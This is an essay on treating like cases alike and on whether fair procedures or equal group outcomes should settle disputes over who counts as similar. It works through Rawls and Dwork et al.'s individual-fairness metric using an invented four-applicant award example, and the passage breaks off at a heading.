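# Fair procedures or equal outcomes when people disagree about who is similar

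## What does it mean to treat similar people similarly, and why do people disagree about who is similar?

The like-cases principle is the rule that a decision-maker should treat people alike when they are alike in the relevant respects. It is one of the oldest ideas about fairness, and people appeal to it whenever someone hands out a scarce good or burdens some people and not others, as when a bank chooses whom to lend to, a university chooses whom to admit, or a welfare office chooses whose claims to check. Hardly anyone rejects the principle, but people disagree about which respects are relevant. Two students with the same marks may have gone to very different schools, for example, and people who agree about every fact of their education can still disagree about whether the two are alike.

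Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have responded to disagreement about who is similar in two main ways. One is to look for a procedure that all sides could accept, even though each would have chosen different criteria. The other is to compare groups instead of individuals and require equal results across them. Both responses are easier to understand once we know how much the principle of treating like cases alike settles by itself.

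The classic statement comes from Book 5 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. A just distribution, he argued, involves at least two people and two shares, and the ratio between the shares matches the ratio between the people. Someone with twice as much of whatever counts receives twice as much of the good, and equal people receive equal shares. Quarrels begin, he wrote, when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. Aristotle also recognized that his formula leaves open what counts as merit. Everyone agrees that shares should follow merit, he observed, but supporters of democracy identify it with free status, supporters of oligarchy with wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy with excellence, so they can all apply the formula correctly and still arrive at different distributions.

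### Four applicants and two yardsticks

In an invented example, four applicants, A, B, C and D, compete for two awards. They all took the same test, but A and C went to well-funded schools, while B and D went to poorly funded ones. One way to compare the applicants is by raw score. Another is to add 10 points to the scores of those from poorly funded schools.

| Applicant | School | Raw score | Adjusted score |
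|---|---|---|---|
| A | Well funded | 80 | 80 |
| B | Poorly funded | 70 | 80 |
| C | Well funded | 70 | 70 |
| D | Poorly funded | 60 | 70 |

B and C are alike on the raw score. On the adjusted score, B is like A, and C is like D. Each score gives a simple similarity metric, a rule that assigns a number to how different two people are for a particular task, with 0 meaning no relevant difference. The two metrics give the same result only for pairs from the same kind of school. On both, A is 10 points ahead of C, and B is 10 points ahead of D. For pairs from different kinds of school, the gap depends on the metric. Moving from the raw to the adjusted score shrinks the gap between A and B from 10 points to 0, for instance, and widens the gap between B and C from 0 to 10.

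If the committee gives the awards to A and B, someone who favors the raw score can object that C did as well as B and got nothing. If it gives them to A and C, someone who favors the adjusted score can object that B did as well as A and better than C. Both objectors are applying the like-cases principle correctly.

### Whether the principle is empty

The American law professor Peter Westen thought this was no accident. In *The Empty Idea of Equality*, Westen (1982) argued that the idea that likes should be treated alike has lasted for thousands of years because it has no content that anyone could reject. Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, sets out the argument before attacking it. No two people are alike in every respect, so a principle that covered only perfectly similar people would cover nobody. Any two people are alike in some respect, so if any likeness were enough, the principle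 would demand the same treatment for everybody. Both readings are absurd, so "alike" must mean morally alike in a certain respect. Nobody can observe moral alikeness the way they observe height, because it follows from a standard for who should get which treatment.

Once the committee has such a standard, however, the principle seems to add nothing. Suppose the standard gives an award to everyone with an adjusted score of 80. A and B each get an award for scoring 80, and the committee never needs to compare them. Westen concluded that lawyers and moralists should give up the language of equality and talk directly about rights. He also thought the language of equality leads people into confusion and logical errors.

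Among the critics, Chemerinsky's *In Defense of Equality* (1983) replied that all this proves only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. An insufficient principle can still be necessary, and Chemerinsky held that equality is the only concept from which we learn that different treatment of people matters. Suppose the committee announces that raw scores alone will count, then gives B an award and turns C away without a word. The committee owes C an explanation, even if C has no theory of merit. Westen maintained in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983) that equality is empty by its very meaning.

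Kent Greenawalt, another legal scholar, looked for a case in which the principle makes a difference on its own. In his example, as Hellman (2014) recounts it in *Equality Under the Law*, identical twins with identical backgrounds commit a burglary together and are equally to blame. It is unclear whether they should get probation or prison. The first twin gets probation. The judge who sentences the second twin believes both should have gone to prison, but Greenawalt held that this judge still has a reason to choose probation. Since the judge's own standard points to prison, the reason must come from the comparison with the first twin.

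The example is good, but it may depend on the first twin's sentence being lenient and the choice between sentences being close. Few people would think that wrongly jailing one innocent twin gives a court a reason to jail the other. In *Precedent and Fairness*, Perry (2023) defends the more guarded claim that fairness favours treating like cases alike if that means treating them correctly. In the judge's own view, giving the second twin probation does not meet that condition.

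Burton objects on different grounds, arguing that the rules Westen wanted to keep are just as empty as the equality he wanted to drop. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but those words do not settle whether it covers someone who hangs the state governor in effigy. A court has to decide whether the act is more like making a speech against the governor or more like hanging a person, which is a judgment about which cases are alike. Anyone who rejects equality because it depends on an outside standard would therefore have to reject rules too, and legal argument would become impossible. This objection does not give the like-cases principle any content, but it does mean that the committee cannot resolve its difficulty by talking about rules instead of likeness.

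More recently, Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, formalized the principle and derived from it both Aristotle's rule of proportion and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity, which requires a government to act on one coherent set of principles toward all its citizens. On their analysis, the principle has the opposite problem from the vacuity Westen described, because it determines the outcome of far more cases than anyone would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would find untenable.

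For the four applicants, the exchange leaves two modest but usable requirements. The committee must have a reason for scoring B and C by different standards, and when it treats two applicants differently, it must explain why to them. The principle of equality can't settle whether the 10 points belong in the score, as Chemerinsky in effect admits when he concedes that equality is insufficient.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a real dispute of this kind. Many US states and localities use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated black defendants high risk far more often than white ones. Defenders of the tool replied that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. The Encyclopedia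 observes that the like-cases principle supports comparing people with the same later conduct, as ProPublica did, or people with the same score, as the tool's defenders did.

### What the disagreement is about

Disputes about who is similar tend to mix at least four separate questions: what the task is for, which traits are relevant to it, how well anyone has measured those traits, and whether a difference should still count if its cause was unfair.

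One source of disagreement is purpose. Aristotle asked in the *Politics* "equality or inequality of what?" and answered with flute players. The best flutes should go to the best players, even if others are better born or better looking, because high birth does not make anyone play better. This case is easy because everybody knows what a flute is for. The purpose of an award is less clear. It might be to honour work already done, to pick out the people who will do best at university, or to bring in people who would otherwise never go. B and C look alike if the award is for performance on the test, but B is ahead if it is for achievement against the odds. A practice can also serve more than one purpose. At airports, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, everyone's bags are scanned although passengers do not all pose the same risk, and people tend to see that uniformity as fair.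 Someone who cared only about finding weapons might sort the passengers differently.

People who agree about the purpose can still disagree about which traits serve it. Aristotle treated this as partly a question of fact. Wealth and birth would count in handing out flutes if they contributed to flute-playing, and they do not. He accepted more traits for political office. He thought the noble, the free-born and the rich all have some claim, because a state needs free people and taxpayers, though it needs justice and valour just as much. An awards committee that wants to predict success at university must similarly ask whether persistence, a good interview or the applicant's school helps predict it. Evidence can help answer that, provided the members have already agreed on what success is.

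Even if everyone agrees that mathematical ability is what matters, the test may measure it inaccurately. If the test covers topics that the poorly funded schools had no one to teach, B's 70 may reflect as much ability as A's 80, and the extra 10 points correct the test's error. The committee could check this by following earlier award-holders through university to see whether students like B did as well as students like A. If they did only as well as students like C, the correction is a mistake.

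The question about causes remains even when the measurement is perfect. Suppose the test is accurate, B knows less mathematics than A, and the difference comes entirely from how the schools are funded. One committee member says that the funding was unfair and that the committee would pass the unfairness on by counting the difference. Another says that the committee did not fund the schools, that it has to choose among applicants as they are now, and that C, who would lose out to B, did not cause the gap either. A follow-up study would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the facts.

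So two members may both vote for the 10-point adjustment for different reasons, one because the test is inaccurate and the other because the schools were unequal. If new data showed that raw scores predict university results equally well for both kinds of school, the first member ought to change sides, but the second would have no reason to. They should also disagree about the size of the adjustment, because the first wants it to match the error in the test and the second wants it to match the effect of the funding, and those amounts need not be the same.

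### Judging the procedure and judging the result

If a committee cannot settle such questions, people might judge it by how it made its decision. Procedural fairness concerns how someone makes a decision, regardless of the results. Outcome-based fairness concerns who ends up with what, and in this area it usually involves comparing groups. If the awards go to A and C, a critic concerned with procedure will ask whether the committee announced its criteria and kept to them. A critic concerned with outcomes can object immediately that both winners come from well-funded schools, perhaps citing statistical parity, which requires equal success rates across groups.

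How much a fair procedure can justify depends on whether there is a right answer to reach. In *A Theory of Justice*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) drew the standard distinctions between procedures by asking whether a standard for the right result exists independently of the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to reach that result.

Perfect procedural justice meets both conditions. Suppose several people want to share a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece. A cutter who wants as much cake as possible will cut equal slices, because the others would leave any smaller slice behind. Solum (2004), in *Procedural Justice*, remarks that a compass and some geometry would be more reliable but seem like too much trouble for a cake, so perhaps people like the rule because it gets close to equality with reasonable effort.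 He also describes a version for larger groups. One person cuts what looks like a fair share, and each of the others in turn either trims it or passes. The last person to touch the slice takes it, and the rest repeat the process with the remaining cake. Rawls thought that perfect procedural justice was rare, if not impossible, in cases of much practical interest.

A criminal trial is his example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is a guilty verdict if and only if the defendant committed the offence, but no set of trial rules guarantees it. A court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent person, and the result is unjust even though nobody did anything wrong.

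Pure procedural justice covers cases where no independent standard of a right result exists and a fair procedure makes its result fair. Rawls's example is gambling. If people enter freely into a series of bets, each with zero expected gain, and nobody cheats, then the distribution of cash at the end is fair, or at least not unfair, whatever it is. (The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon, in its entry *Procedural justice* (2015), uses a lottery instead: no ticket-holder is the right winner until the draw has picked one.)

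Rawls attached two conditions. The first is that people must actually carry out the procedure. Almost any distribution of money could have come from fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't justify it. Likewise, a committee that simply picks A and C cannot defend itself by saying that a fair draw might have picked them too. The second condition is that a society's main institutions must be just and give people fair equality of opportunity before a distribution can be left to pure procedure. Rawls had those institutions in mind rather than single decisions. A society with badly unequal schools seems to fail this second condition.

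It is not obvious which type the award belongs to. If the raw score is the right standard, adding up the marks correctly comes close to perfect procedural justice, apart from the tie between B and C. If the right standard is ability, which the test only estimates, the award is more like a trial. It is like gambling only if there is no right answer about who should win, and disagreement alone does not establish that. Jurors disagree about whether a defendant committed the crime, even though the defendant either did or did not. If the dispute over the 10 points is like the jurors' disagreement, a fair procedure may give the people arguing good reason to accept a wrong result, whereas if the award is like gambling and the background is also fair, the result of a fair procedure cannot be wrong.

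### Making the rule and applying it

People often confuse two senses of the word "procedure". A rule-making procedure settles which criteria the committee will use. It includes who has a say, what reasons the committee gives and how people can appeal. A rule-applying procedure is how the committee applies those criteria to individuals, including which facts it uses and whether it uses them consistently.

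The choice of a yardstick can be fair when its application is not, and vice versa. Suppose that a board drawn entirely from well-funded schools adopts the raw score in a closed meeting, and its examiners then mark every paper without seeing the names and add up the marks correctly. They have applied the yardstick faultlessly, but nobody from B's or D's school had any part in choosing it. Or suppose that the 10-point adjustment is adopted through an open consultation, but a clerk adds the points for B and forgets them for D. D would not have won an award even with the points, but still has a legitimate complaint.

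When an official answers a complaint by saying that everyone went through the same process, the official is usually defending how the rule was applied. This is a good reply to a charge of favouritism, but it does not meet the objection that the test had the wrong purpose, or that the committee should have allowed for unequal schools, because those are objections to the rule itself. Solum's theory of procedural justice covers the application of general rules to particular cases and sets aside the part that courts play in making the rules. Conclusions about fair hearings drawn from such a theory therefore do not automatically apply to the choice of criteria. Rawls's examples also differ in whether they concern the rules as well as their application. The trial takes the criminal law as given and concerns only its application, whereas the gamblers both accept the terms of the bets and play without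 cheating.

The line between the two is not perfectly sharp, and Burton's argument about rules explains why. Before applying a rule to a case, someone has to choose the rule, decide what its terms mean, describe the facts and interpret that description. Suppose B's school was short of money for years and received a large grant last spring. The phrase "poorly funded" doesn't settle whether the school qualifies, so the clerk must decide which other schools it most resembles. B's lead over C depends on that decision, and the people who took part in the consultation may never have considered the question.

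## What happens to a formal rule of similar treatment when its metric is disputed?

The like-cases principle has a mathematical version, which computer scientists call individual fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined it for any process that sorts people into outcomes, such as university admissions or an advertising network that decides which credit card to show each visitor to a website. The definition is an inequality that has to hold for every pair of people x and y:

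D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

M is the decision rule, which assigns each person a chance of each possible outcome. Mx is person x's set of chances, and My is person y's. D measures how far apart those chances are, and d, the similarity metric, measures how far apart the two people are for the task at hand. In words, two people's chances may differ by no more than the people do.

For an award that each applicant either gets or doesn't get, D can be the difference between two applicants' chances of getting it. If x and y are 0.1 apart and x has a 70% chance, y's chance must be between 60% and 80%. People at distance 0 must have identical chances, and people at distance 1 can have any chances. The definition uses chances because definite outcomes often don't allow fine enough distinctions. If two applicants are exactly alike and only one award is left, the committee can't give them the same result without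 wasting the award, but it can give them equal chances by tossing a coin.

Many rules satisfy the inequality, and giving everyone the same chance of each outcome always does, whatever the metric. Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose among the permitted rules by putting a number on its loss from giving each outcome to each person. A computer then finds the rule with the lowest expected loss that satisfies the inequality for every pair of people, by solving a linear program, which it can do efficiently. The losses reflect the decision-maker's own aims, so two advertisers bound by the same metric of creditworthiness could still target different customers, one people with good credit and the other people with poor credit. The metric comes from outside because Dwork and colleagues wanted a guarantee that did not depend on trusting the advertiser.

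### The two yardsticks as metrics

In the awards example, A, B, C and D have raw scores of 80, 70, 70 and 60. The adjusted score adds 10 points for B and D, who went to poorly funded schools. Each score gives a metric once someone fixes the scale, for example by dividing every gap by the largest one, which is 20 points on the raw score and 10 on the adjusted score.

| Pair | Distance on the raw metric | Distance on the adjusted metric |
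|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and D | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 0 | 1 |
| B and D | 0.5 | 1 |
| C and D | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the committee wants its two winners to have the highest possible total raw score. Under the raw metric, the best permitted rule gives A, B, C and D chances of 1, ½, ½ and 0, so A wins and a coin toss decides between B and C. Under the adjusted metric, the best permitted rule gives them chances of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so A and B win. The winners' raw scores add up to 150 in every case, so this committee gains nothing by choosing one metric over the other.

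The applicants have something to gain, and each set of chances breaks the rule under the other metric. Chances of 1, ½, ½ and 0 treat A differently from B, and C differently from D, although both pairs are at distance 0 on the adjusted metric. Chances of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give B an award and C nothing, although B and C are at distance 0 on the raw metric. The chances of A and C also differ by 1, as do those of B and D, but the raw metric allows a difference of only 0.5. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but it only compares chances with a metric that somebody has already chosen.

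The choice of metric can leave the committee worse off by its own standard. If the committee values adjusted scores but a regulator imposes the raw metric, its best permitted rule is again 1, ½, ½ and 0. The winners' expected total adjusted score is then 155, compared with 160 if the committee could choose A and B.

People who agree on a measure of similarity can still disagree about its scale. Dwork and colleagues point out that, with this way of measuring D, very dissimilar people should be close to 1 apart. Somebody still has to decide how many points make two people very dissimilar. If 20 points counted as a complete difference on the adjusted score as well, A's and B's chances could be at most 0.5 higher than C's and D's. The committee's best rule would then give A and B a chance of ¾ each, and C and D a chance of ¼ each.

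### Where the metric is supposed to come from

According to Dwork and colleagues, the metric should ideally express the ground truth about who is similar for the task. Where ground truth is unavailable, they would accept the best approximation "as agreed upon by society". Citing Rawls, they assumed the metric would be public and open to discussion and continual refinement. They expected that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They called justifying the availability of a metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework.

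They also argued that institutions already use metrics, often without saying so. Lenders compare people by credit score, and some colleges combine test scores and grades. Publishing these metrics would be an improvement even if nobody agreed on them, because C could then see that the committee had added 10 points to B's score and ask why.

How a dispute can be handled depends on whether the metric rests on a ground truth or on agreement. If there is a ground truth, at least one side is mistaken, and evidence may show which, as in a dispute over whether a test underestimates students from poorly funded schools. If the metric depends on agreement, it has no basis while people disagree, and the 2011 paper gives no procedure for reaching agreement beyond public discussion. Dwork and colleagues raised the idea of letting users of an online service choose from a menu of metrics, and asked whether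 it makes sense to apply different metrics to different people. It is hard to see how that would work for a scarce award, because B would choose the adjusted metric and C the raw one, but the distance between B and C has to be a single number.

The mathematics works the same way whether or not the metric is correct. Dwork and colleagues give an example of adjusting a metric: some colleges add points to disadvantaged students' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Their framework can enforce the adjusted metric as easily as the original.

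### The metric and the gap between groups

The choice of metric also determines how unequally a permitted rule can treat groups. Dwork and colleagues proved that, if no two people are more than 1 apart under the metric, the largest gap that individual fairness allows between two groups' success rates equals the Earthmover distance between the groups. If each group is pictured as a pile of earth, this is the smallest average distance, measured by the similarity metric, that the earth in one pile must move to form the other.

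To find this distance with two applicants from each kind of school, we pair each applicant with one from the other kind and choose the pairing with the smallest average distance. On the raw metric, A and B are 0.5 apart, as are C and D, so this pairing averages 0.5. The other pairing also averages 0.5, because A and D are 1 apart and C and B are 0 apart, so the largest permitted gap in average chances is 0.5. Chances of 1, ½, ½ and 0 reach it, since applicants from well-funded schools average ¾ and the others ¼. On the adjusted metric, A and B are 0 apart, as are C and D, so the largest permitted gap is 0. Every rule that satisfies the adjusted metric therefore gives the two kinds of school equal success rates, which is statistical parity.

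The theorem only limits how far the groups' rates can differ, so a committee bound by the raw metric may still choose equal rates, while under the adjusted metric it must. Choosing a metric is therefore partly a choice about group outcomes, and people can also start from the outcome they want and look for a metric that produces it. Dwork and colleagues thought statistical parity insufficient as a definition of fairness, but they described a way to enforce it. Separately, they suggested looking for the metric closest to the original that brings two groups near each other. They connected this suggestion with the view that the original metric misses potential that people could not develop because of unequal access to resources. Someone who accepts that view has a reason for the new metric apart from its results, while someone who rejects it will think the committee chose the result first and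 fitted the metric to it.

### Asking people who is similar

If experts can recognise similarity but can't define it, researchers could question them and work out the metric from their answers. Dwork and colleagues suggested an expert panel and asked how many questions it would take to recover "the right metric". Several later methods are based on that idea but differ in how much disagreement they can work with.

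Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, relies on a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who is free of explicit biases and knows the field. The arbiter answers easy questions about which of two people a third is closer to, such as "Is B more like A or more like C?", and hard questions about the numerical distance between two people. Ilvento's method picks a reference person, uses easy questions to rank everyone else by distance from that person, and then needs only a few hard questions to attach numbers to the ranking. The difference between two people's distances from the reference person gives an estimate of the distance between them. Apart from a small rounding error, this estimate is never too high, though it may be too low, which is safe because it only makes the rule stricter.

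With A as the reference person, an arbiter who favours raw scores would put B and C at distance 0.5 from A and D at 1. An arbiter who favours adjusted scores would put B at 0 and C and D at 1. Subtraction recovers the full metric in either case, so the dispute becomes one over which arbiter to ask. Ilvento's main results assume that there is one arbiter, or that all arbiters agree on every decision, and that the answers are consistent and do not change. A relaxed version allows errors of limited size and lets the arbiter declare a comparison too close to call. This would help an arbiter who hesitates between 0.4 and 0.5, but it would not settle this dispute, in which one side puts B and C at distance 0 from each other and the other side puts them at distance 1.

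*Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018) allows much noisier answers. A panel gives distances for a small random sample of pairs, and individual answers may be wrong as long as they are right on average. A small sample can't ensure similar treatment for every similar pair, so the paper guarantees only that, for each of a large collection of sets of pairs, the average difference in treatment is at most the average distance plus a small error. These sets can be much narrower than whole racial groups. Otherwise, a lender could use one group's higher average credit to justify treating its unqualified members better than another group's qualified members.

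Answers can be right on average only if there is a single metric to judge them against. Suppose half the panel favours the raw score and half the adjusted score. Their average answer is 0.25 for A and B, and 0.5 for B and C. If the committee enforced the average metric on every pair, its best rule would give the applicants chances of 1, ¾, ¼ and 0, with a gap of 0.25 between the two kinds of school. Both sides would object, because nobody on the panel thinks B and C are half alike.

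Kim and colleagues might reply that a compromise can be reasonable. They suggest combining a metric that tracks accuracy with one that corrects for past disadvantage, weighted by how much correction people want. People can at least argue about weights that someone chooses openly, whereas the weights in a panel's average depend on who happened to be on the panel. Changing the mix to three supporters of the raw score for every supporter of the adjusted score, for example, would change the metric.

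The most recent of these methods uses only easy questions. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, assume that there is a true metric of a particular form, in which distance depends on a weighted combination of people's features. Both yardsticks have this form, since each combines the raw score with the type of school and the raw metric merely gives the school a weight of zero. Judges make random mistakes, and they make more of them when the two distances are close. Asked whether B is more like A or C, a judge answers "C" with probability

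exp(d(B, A)²) / [exp(d(B, A)²) + exp(d(B, C)²)]

where exp is the exponential function. An algorithm makes a first estimate of the weights and then improves it step by step until it fits the answers as well as possible. Olson and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people and steps grows. They also tested the method on artificial data and on real records about employment, credit card defaults and diabetes. Systems that they trained to be fair under the estimated metric were almost equally fair under the true one, with differences below 1%. In these experiments a computer generated both the true metric and the judges' answers, so they are good evidence that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, and no evidence that people's judgements fit those assumptions.

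If half the judges answer "A" and half answer "C", the formula fits best when B is equally far from both, even if every judge answered firmly and none believes the distances are equal. Olson and colleagues' main example is judging which of two chest X-rays is more like a third in its evidence of pneumonia. Treating disagreement as error makes sense there, because the patient either has pneumonia or doesn't. It makes much less sense for the two committee members, who agree about what B knows but disagree about whether to count the effects of unfair school funding.

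People do disagree when they judge the same cases. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) reports on a final sample of 20 Americans who said they had served on a jury. Each assessed the same 200 defendants, estimating how likely each defendant was to commit another crime within two years and saying whether the defendant should get bail. On average, participants granted bail to 43.1% of the defendants they considered likely to reoffend, but individual rates ranged from 0% to 95.6%.

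This disagreement is about what to do with people at a given risk, so it does not prove that the judges disagreed about who was similar. The metrics that Wang and colleagues learned from the risk ratings predicted comparisons between new defendants better than a plain distance between the recorded features did. But their approach assumes that defendants should be compared by perceived risk, which is one of the things people dispute.

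Other researchers assume that people agree about fairness more than they disagree, and try to include only the points of agreement in the metric. This is sensible where the disputed pairs are few or unimportant. In the awards example, both sides agree about the order of A and C and the order of B and D, but disagree about how to compare people from different kinds of school. A metric that covered only pairs from the same kind of school would leave out the disputed comparisons, which would protect B and D. The committee could then give both awards to A and C with certainty, because A and C would have the same chance as each other, and so would B and D.

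*A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) reports that task-specific metrics are rarely available, so auditors commonly compare people with their nearest neighbours in the data. If the auditor's file lists test scores but not schools, B's nearest neighbour is C. The auditor has adopted the raw metric, perhaps without noticing the choice.

### Agreement between judges may not be enough

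In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) argues that even a panel in full agreement could produce an unfair metric. Averaging many answers removes random mistakes, but not a mistake that everybody makes. Fleisher cites decades of psychological research on unconscious biases, including racial and gender biases. If most judges unconsciously see students from poorer schools as less able, a larger panel will only make the biased estimate more precise.

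Fleisher concedes that moral philosophy has the same difficulty, because it too relies on human judgements about cases. Philosophers respond by testing those judgements against general principles and revising whichever seems less secure. For metrics, he thinks the best available check is to look at group results as well, since comparing groups can reveal a bias that isn't visible in any single pair. That seems right as a way of detecting possible bias. But under the raw metric, a gap of 0.5 between the two kinds of school might come from the judges' prejudice or from a real difference in what the applicants know, and no one can tell which from the size of the gap.

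Fleisher also objects that a metric presupposes moral judgements about what should count. He imagines a university whose system has learned from past decisions to favour white applicants. Its predictions of success are accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds black students back. A second university's system has learned from a policy of adding points to black applicants' test scores, partly because they have less access to test preparation. Either system could be made individually fair by choosing a suitable metric. Most people would see a large moral difference between the two, but they can't derive it from the formal rule, because they have to decide which uses of race are acceptable before they can specify the metric.

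Defenders can accept this and claim a smaller role for the metric. Dwork and colleagues already expected society to supply moral content, and people who have settled particular comparisons can record their judgements in a metric and use the inequality to find violations. Fleisher calls this reply promising, though he notes that it means giving up the claim to define fairness. The metric is then a tool for the rule-applying procedure. Once the committee has decided to add the 10 points, checking the inequality would reveal that a clerk had forgotten to add them for B, because B would fall behind A although the adjusted metric puts the two at distance 0. The check would not reveal the same mistake for D, who gets no award either way. It also does not help with the rule-making procedure, where the committee decides whether to add the points at all.

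A metric also needs similarity judgements that are consistent as distances, and Fleisher doubts that they always are. In his example, a committee can't decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. They have the same grades and test scores. Claire then retakes the test and scores 20 points more, but the committee still can't decide. Fleisher takes this indecision to mean that Bridget and Claire are exactly as far as each other from a third applicant, Alice, the ideal student, both before and after the retake. But the retake brought Claire closer to Alice and left Bridget's distance unchanged, so no set of numbers can fit all these judgements.

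The argument depends on treating distance from Alice as a measure of quality. Dwork and colleagues remark that this reading suits a credit score but becomes unclear once a metric covers several attributes. A defender could therefore say that the committee's indecision about whom to prefer doesn't commit it to treating any distances as equal. The committee would still have to specify how far apart a volunteer and a science prizewinner are, and Fleisher's example makes it doubtful that there is a precise answer.

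### How much the inequality rules out

Individual fairness can permit decisions that almost everyone would call unfair. Fleisher imagines an admissions system that rejects every applicant. Everyone's chance of admission is 0, so the inequality holds on any metric, yet applicants who would have done well can reasonably complain. One reply is that the system is unjust or harmful without being unfair. Fleisher answers that a rejected applicant who called it unfair would not be misusing the word. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, points out that rejecting everyone need not discriminate against any group, and that it would serve a university that needs accurate predictions very badly. The optimisation would usually avoid it for that reason, which leaves the applicants protected only by the university's self-interest.

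The inequality can also forbid too much. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan, who observe that a similar formal version of the like-cases principle rules out sharp cut-offs, such as a minimum driving age. Someone a day too young to drive hardly differs from someone just old enough, so their chances of getting a licence would have to be almost the same.

How much the inequality forbids depends heavily on how much information the metric uses. Räz considers records detailed enough to tell everybody apart, perhaps because they include fingerprints or complete DNA sequences, together with a metric that puts any two different people at distance 1. Two people's chances can't differ by more than 1, so every decision rule is individually fair. If the records are instead so sparse that everyone looks the same, everyone must get the same treatment. These two cases are mathematical counterparts of the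 two absurd readings in Westen's argument, on which the like-cases principle covers either nobody or everybody.

No sensible regulator would choose such an extreme metric, but Räz notes that less extreme metrics have the same problem to a lesser degree. The more weight a metric puts on features that distinguish individuals, the more freedom the decision-maker has. He also considers the reply that the rule is meant to require a choice of metric, because this forces people to make their ideas of fairness explicit. He sees some merit in this, but asks why people should have to express those ideas as distances.

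Distances between applicants don't show who ranks higher. On the raw metric, chances of 0, ½, ½ and 1 for A, B, C and D are as acceptable as 1, ½, ½ and 0, although the first set guarantees an award to D, who has the lowest score. Räz proves that subtler manipulations are also possible. Suppose a hiring system scores applicants from 0 to 1, and one group has unusually many members between 0.4 and 0.5. Someone could give everyone in that range a score of 0.4 and take 0.1 off every higher score. No two scores move further apart, so the inequality still holds. But if equal shares of both groups score above 0.5, the average falls further for the group with more members in the range. Räz recommends combining individual fairness with group measures and, where order matters, requiring a rule to preserve it.

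*What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) proposes conditions that any definition of individual fairness should meet. The definition should rest on comparisons, and every violation should produce a finite piece of evidence, such as a pair of people whom the rule treats too differently. It should also have a direction, for instance through a ranking of the possible decisions, to show who in the pair was worse off. This would turn an abstract violation into a complaint that a particular person could bring, and Ben-David and colleagues hope that such evidence can support appeals and fit into legal frameworks. A ranking of decisions would not by itself rule out the reversed chances, since that also takes a ranking of the applicants.

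They also present ways to compare imperfectly fair rules, which could help when no rule satisfies everyone. A simple measure would be the largest amount by which the difference between any two people's chances exceeds the permitted difference. The adjusted side's preferred rule, with chances of 1, 1, 0 and 0, exceeds the raw metric's limit by 1, for B and C. The raw side's preferred rule, with chances of 1, ½, ½ and 0, exceeds the adjusted metric's limit by only 0.5, so it seems to impose less on its opponents. But if 20 points count as a complete difference on both scores, the adjusted side's best rule is ¾, ¾, ¼ and ¼, which also exceeds the raw limit by 0.5, so neither side's rule imposes more than the other's.

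## Why might disagreement about similarity favour a fair procedure?

No similarity metric can settle a dispute about which metric to use. People who disagree about who is similar can instead try to agree on a procedure for deciding, and then accept the result even if they would have chosen a different one. The argument for this has four steps.

1. People reasonably disagree about which differences between people matter.
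2. Someone has to decide anyway.
3. People who disagree about which differences matter can still agree on a procedure for deciding.
4. So a result that comes from the agreed procedure is fair, or at least legitimate.

In the awards example, supporters of the raw score and supporters of the adjusted score agree that A should get one of the two awards and D should get neither. They disagree about B and C, whose raw scores are equal but whose adjusted scores differ by 10 points because B went to a poorly funded school. The committee can't wait for them to agree, because neither B nor C gets an award while it waits.

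The word "reasonably" limits the first step. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, call a moral disagreement reasonable when the outlooks behind it are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, such as tolerance and respect for individual rights. A committee member who simply wants to keep poorer students out doesn't meet this standard, so the procedure doesn't have to be one that this member would accept.

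### Fair, or only legitimate

The two possible conclusions in step 4, that a decision is legitimate and that its result is fair, are very different. A decision is legitimate if the people who made it had the moral authority to do so, which gives others a reason to go along with it. A result is fair if it treats people as they ought to be treated in comparison with each other. Writers on health policy use the words slightly differently. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, a case study of a scheme for managing waiting times, uses "fairness" to mean the conditions of a process that make its results morally acceptable.

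A result can be legitimate without being right. Schuster and Kilov point out that people whose candidate loses an election have a political reason to accept the outcome, even if they don't believe the voters chose well. Likewise, C could admit that the committee had the right to give the second award to B and still think it treated C unfairly. A result could also be fair but not legitimate, for example if a clerk with no authority changed the list of winners and the new list happened to be the one that people ought to have chosen.

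The agreed procedure makes the result fair only if there is no independent right answer about who should win the award, which is the condition for pure procedural justice. Disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no such answer. The argument therefore supports the claim that the result is legitimate much more easily than the claim that it is fair.

Step 3 also needs care. If everybody knows that a board of head teachers from well-funded schools will choose the raw score, B and C will disagree about the board for the same reasons they disagree about the score. People will therefore probably rarely agree on a procedure when they can foresee its result. Defenders of the argument usually make the more modest claim that people have good reason to accept certain procedures whether or not they expect to win.

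### Hampshire on hearing the other side

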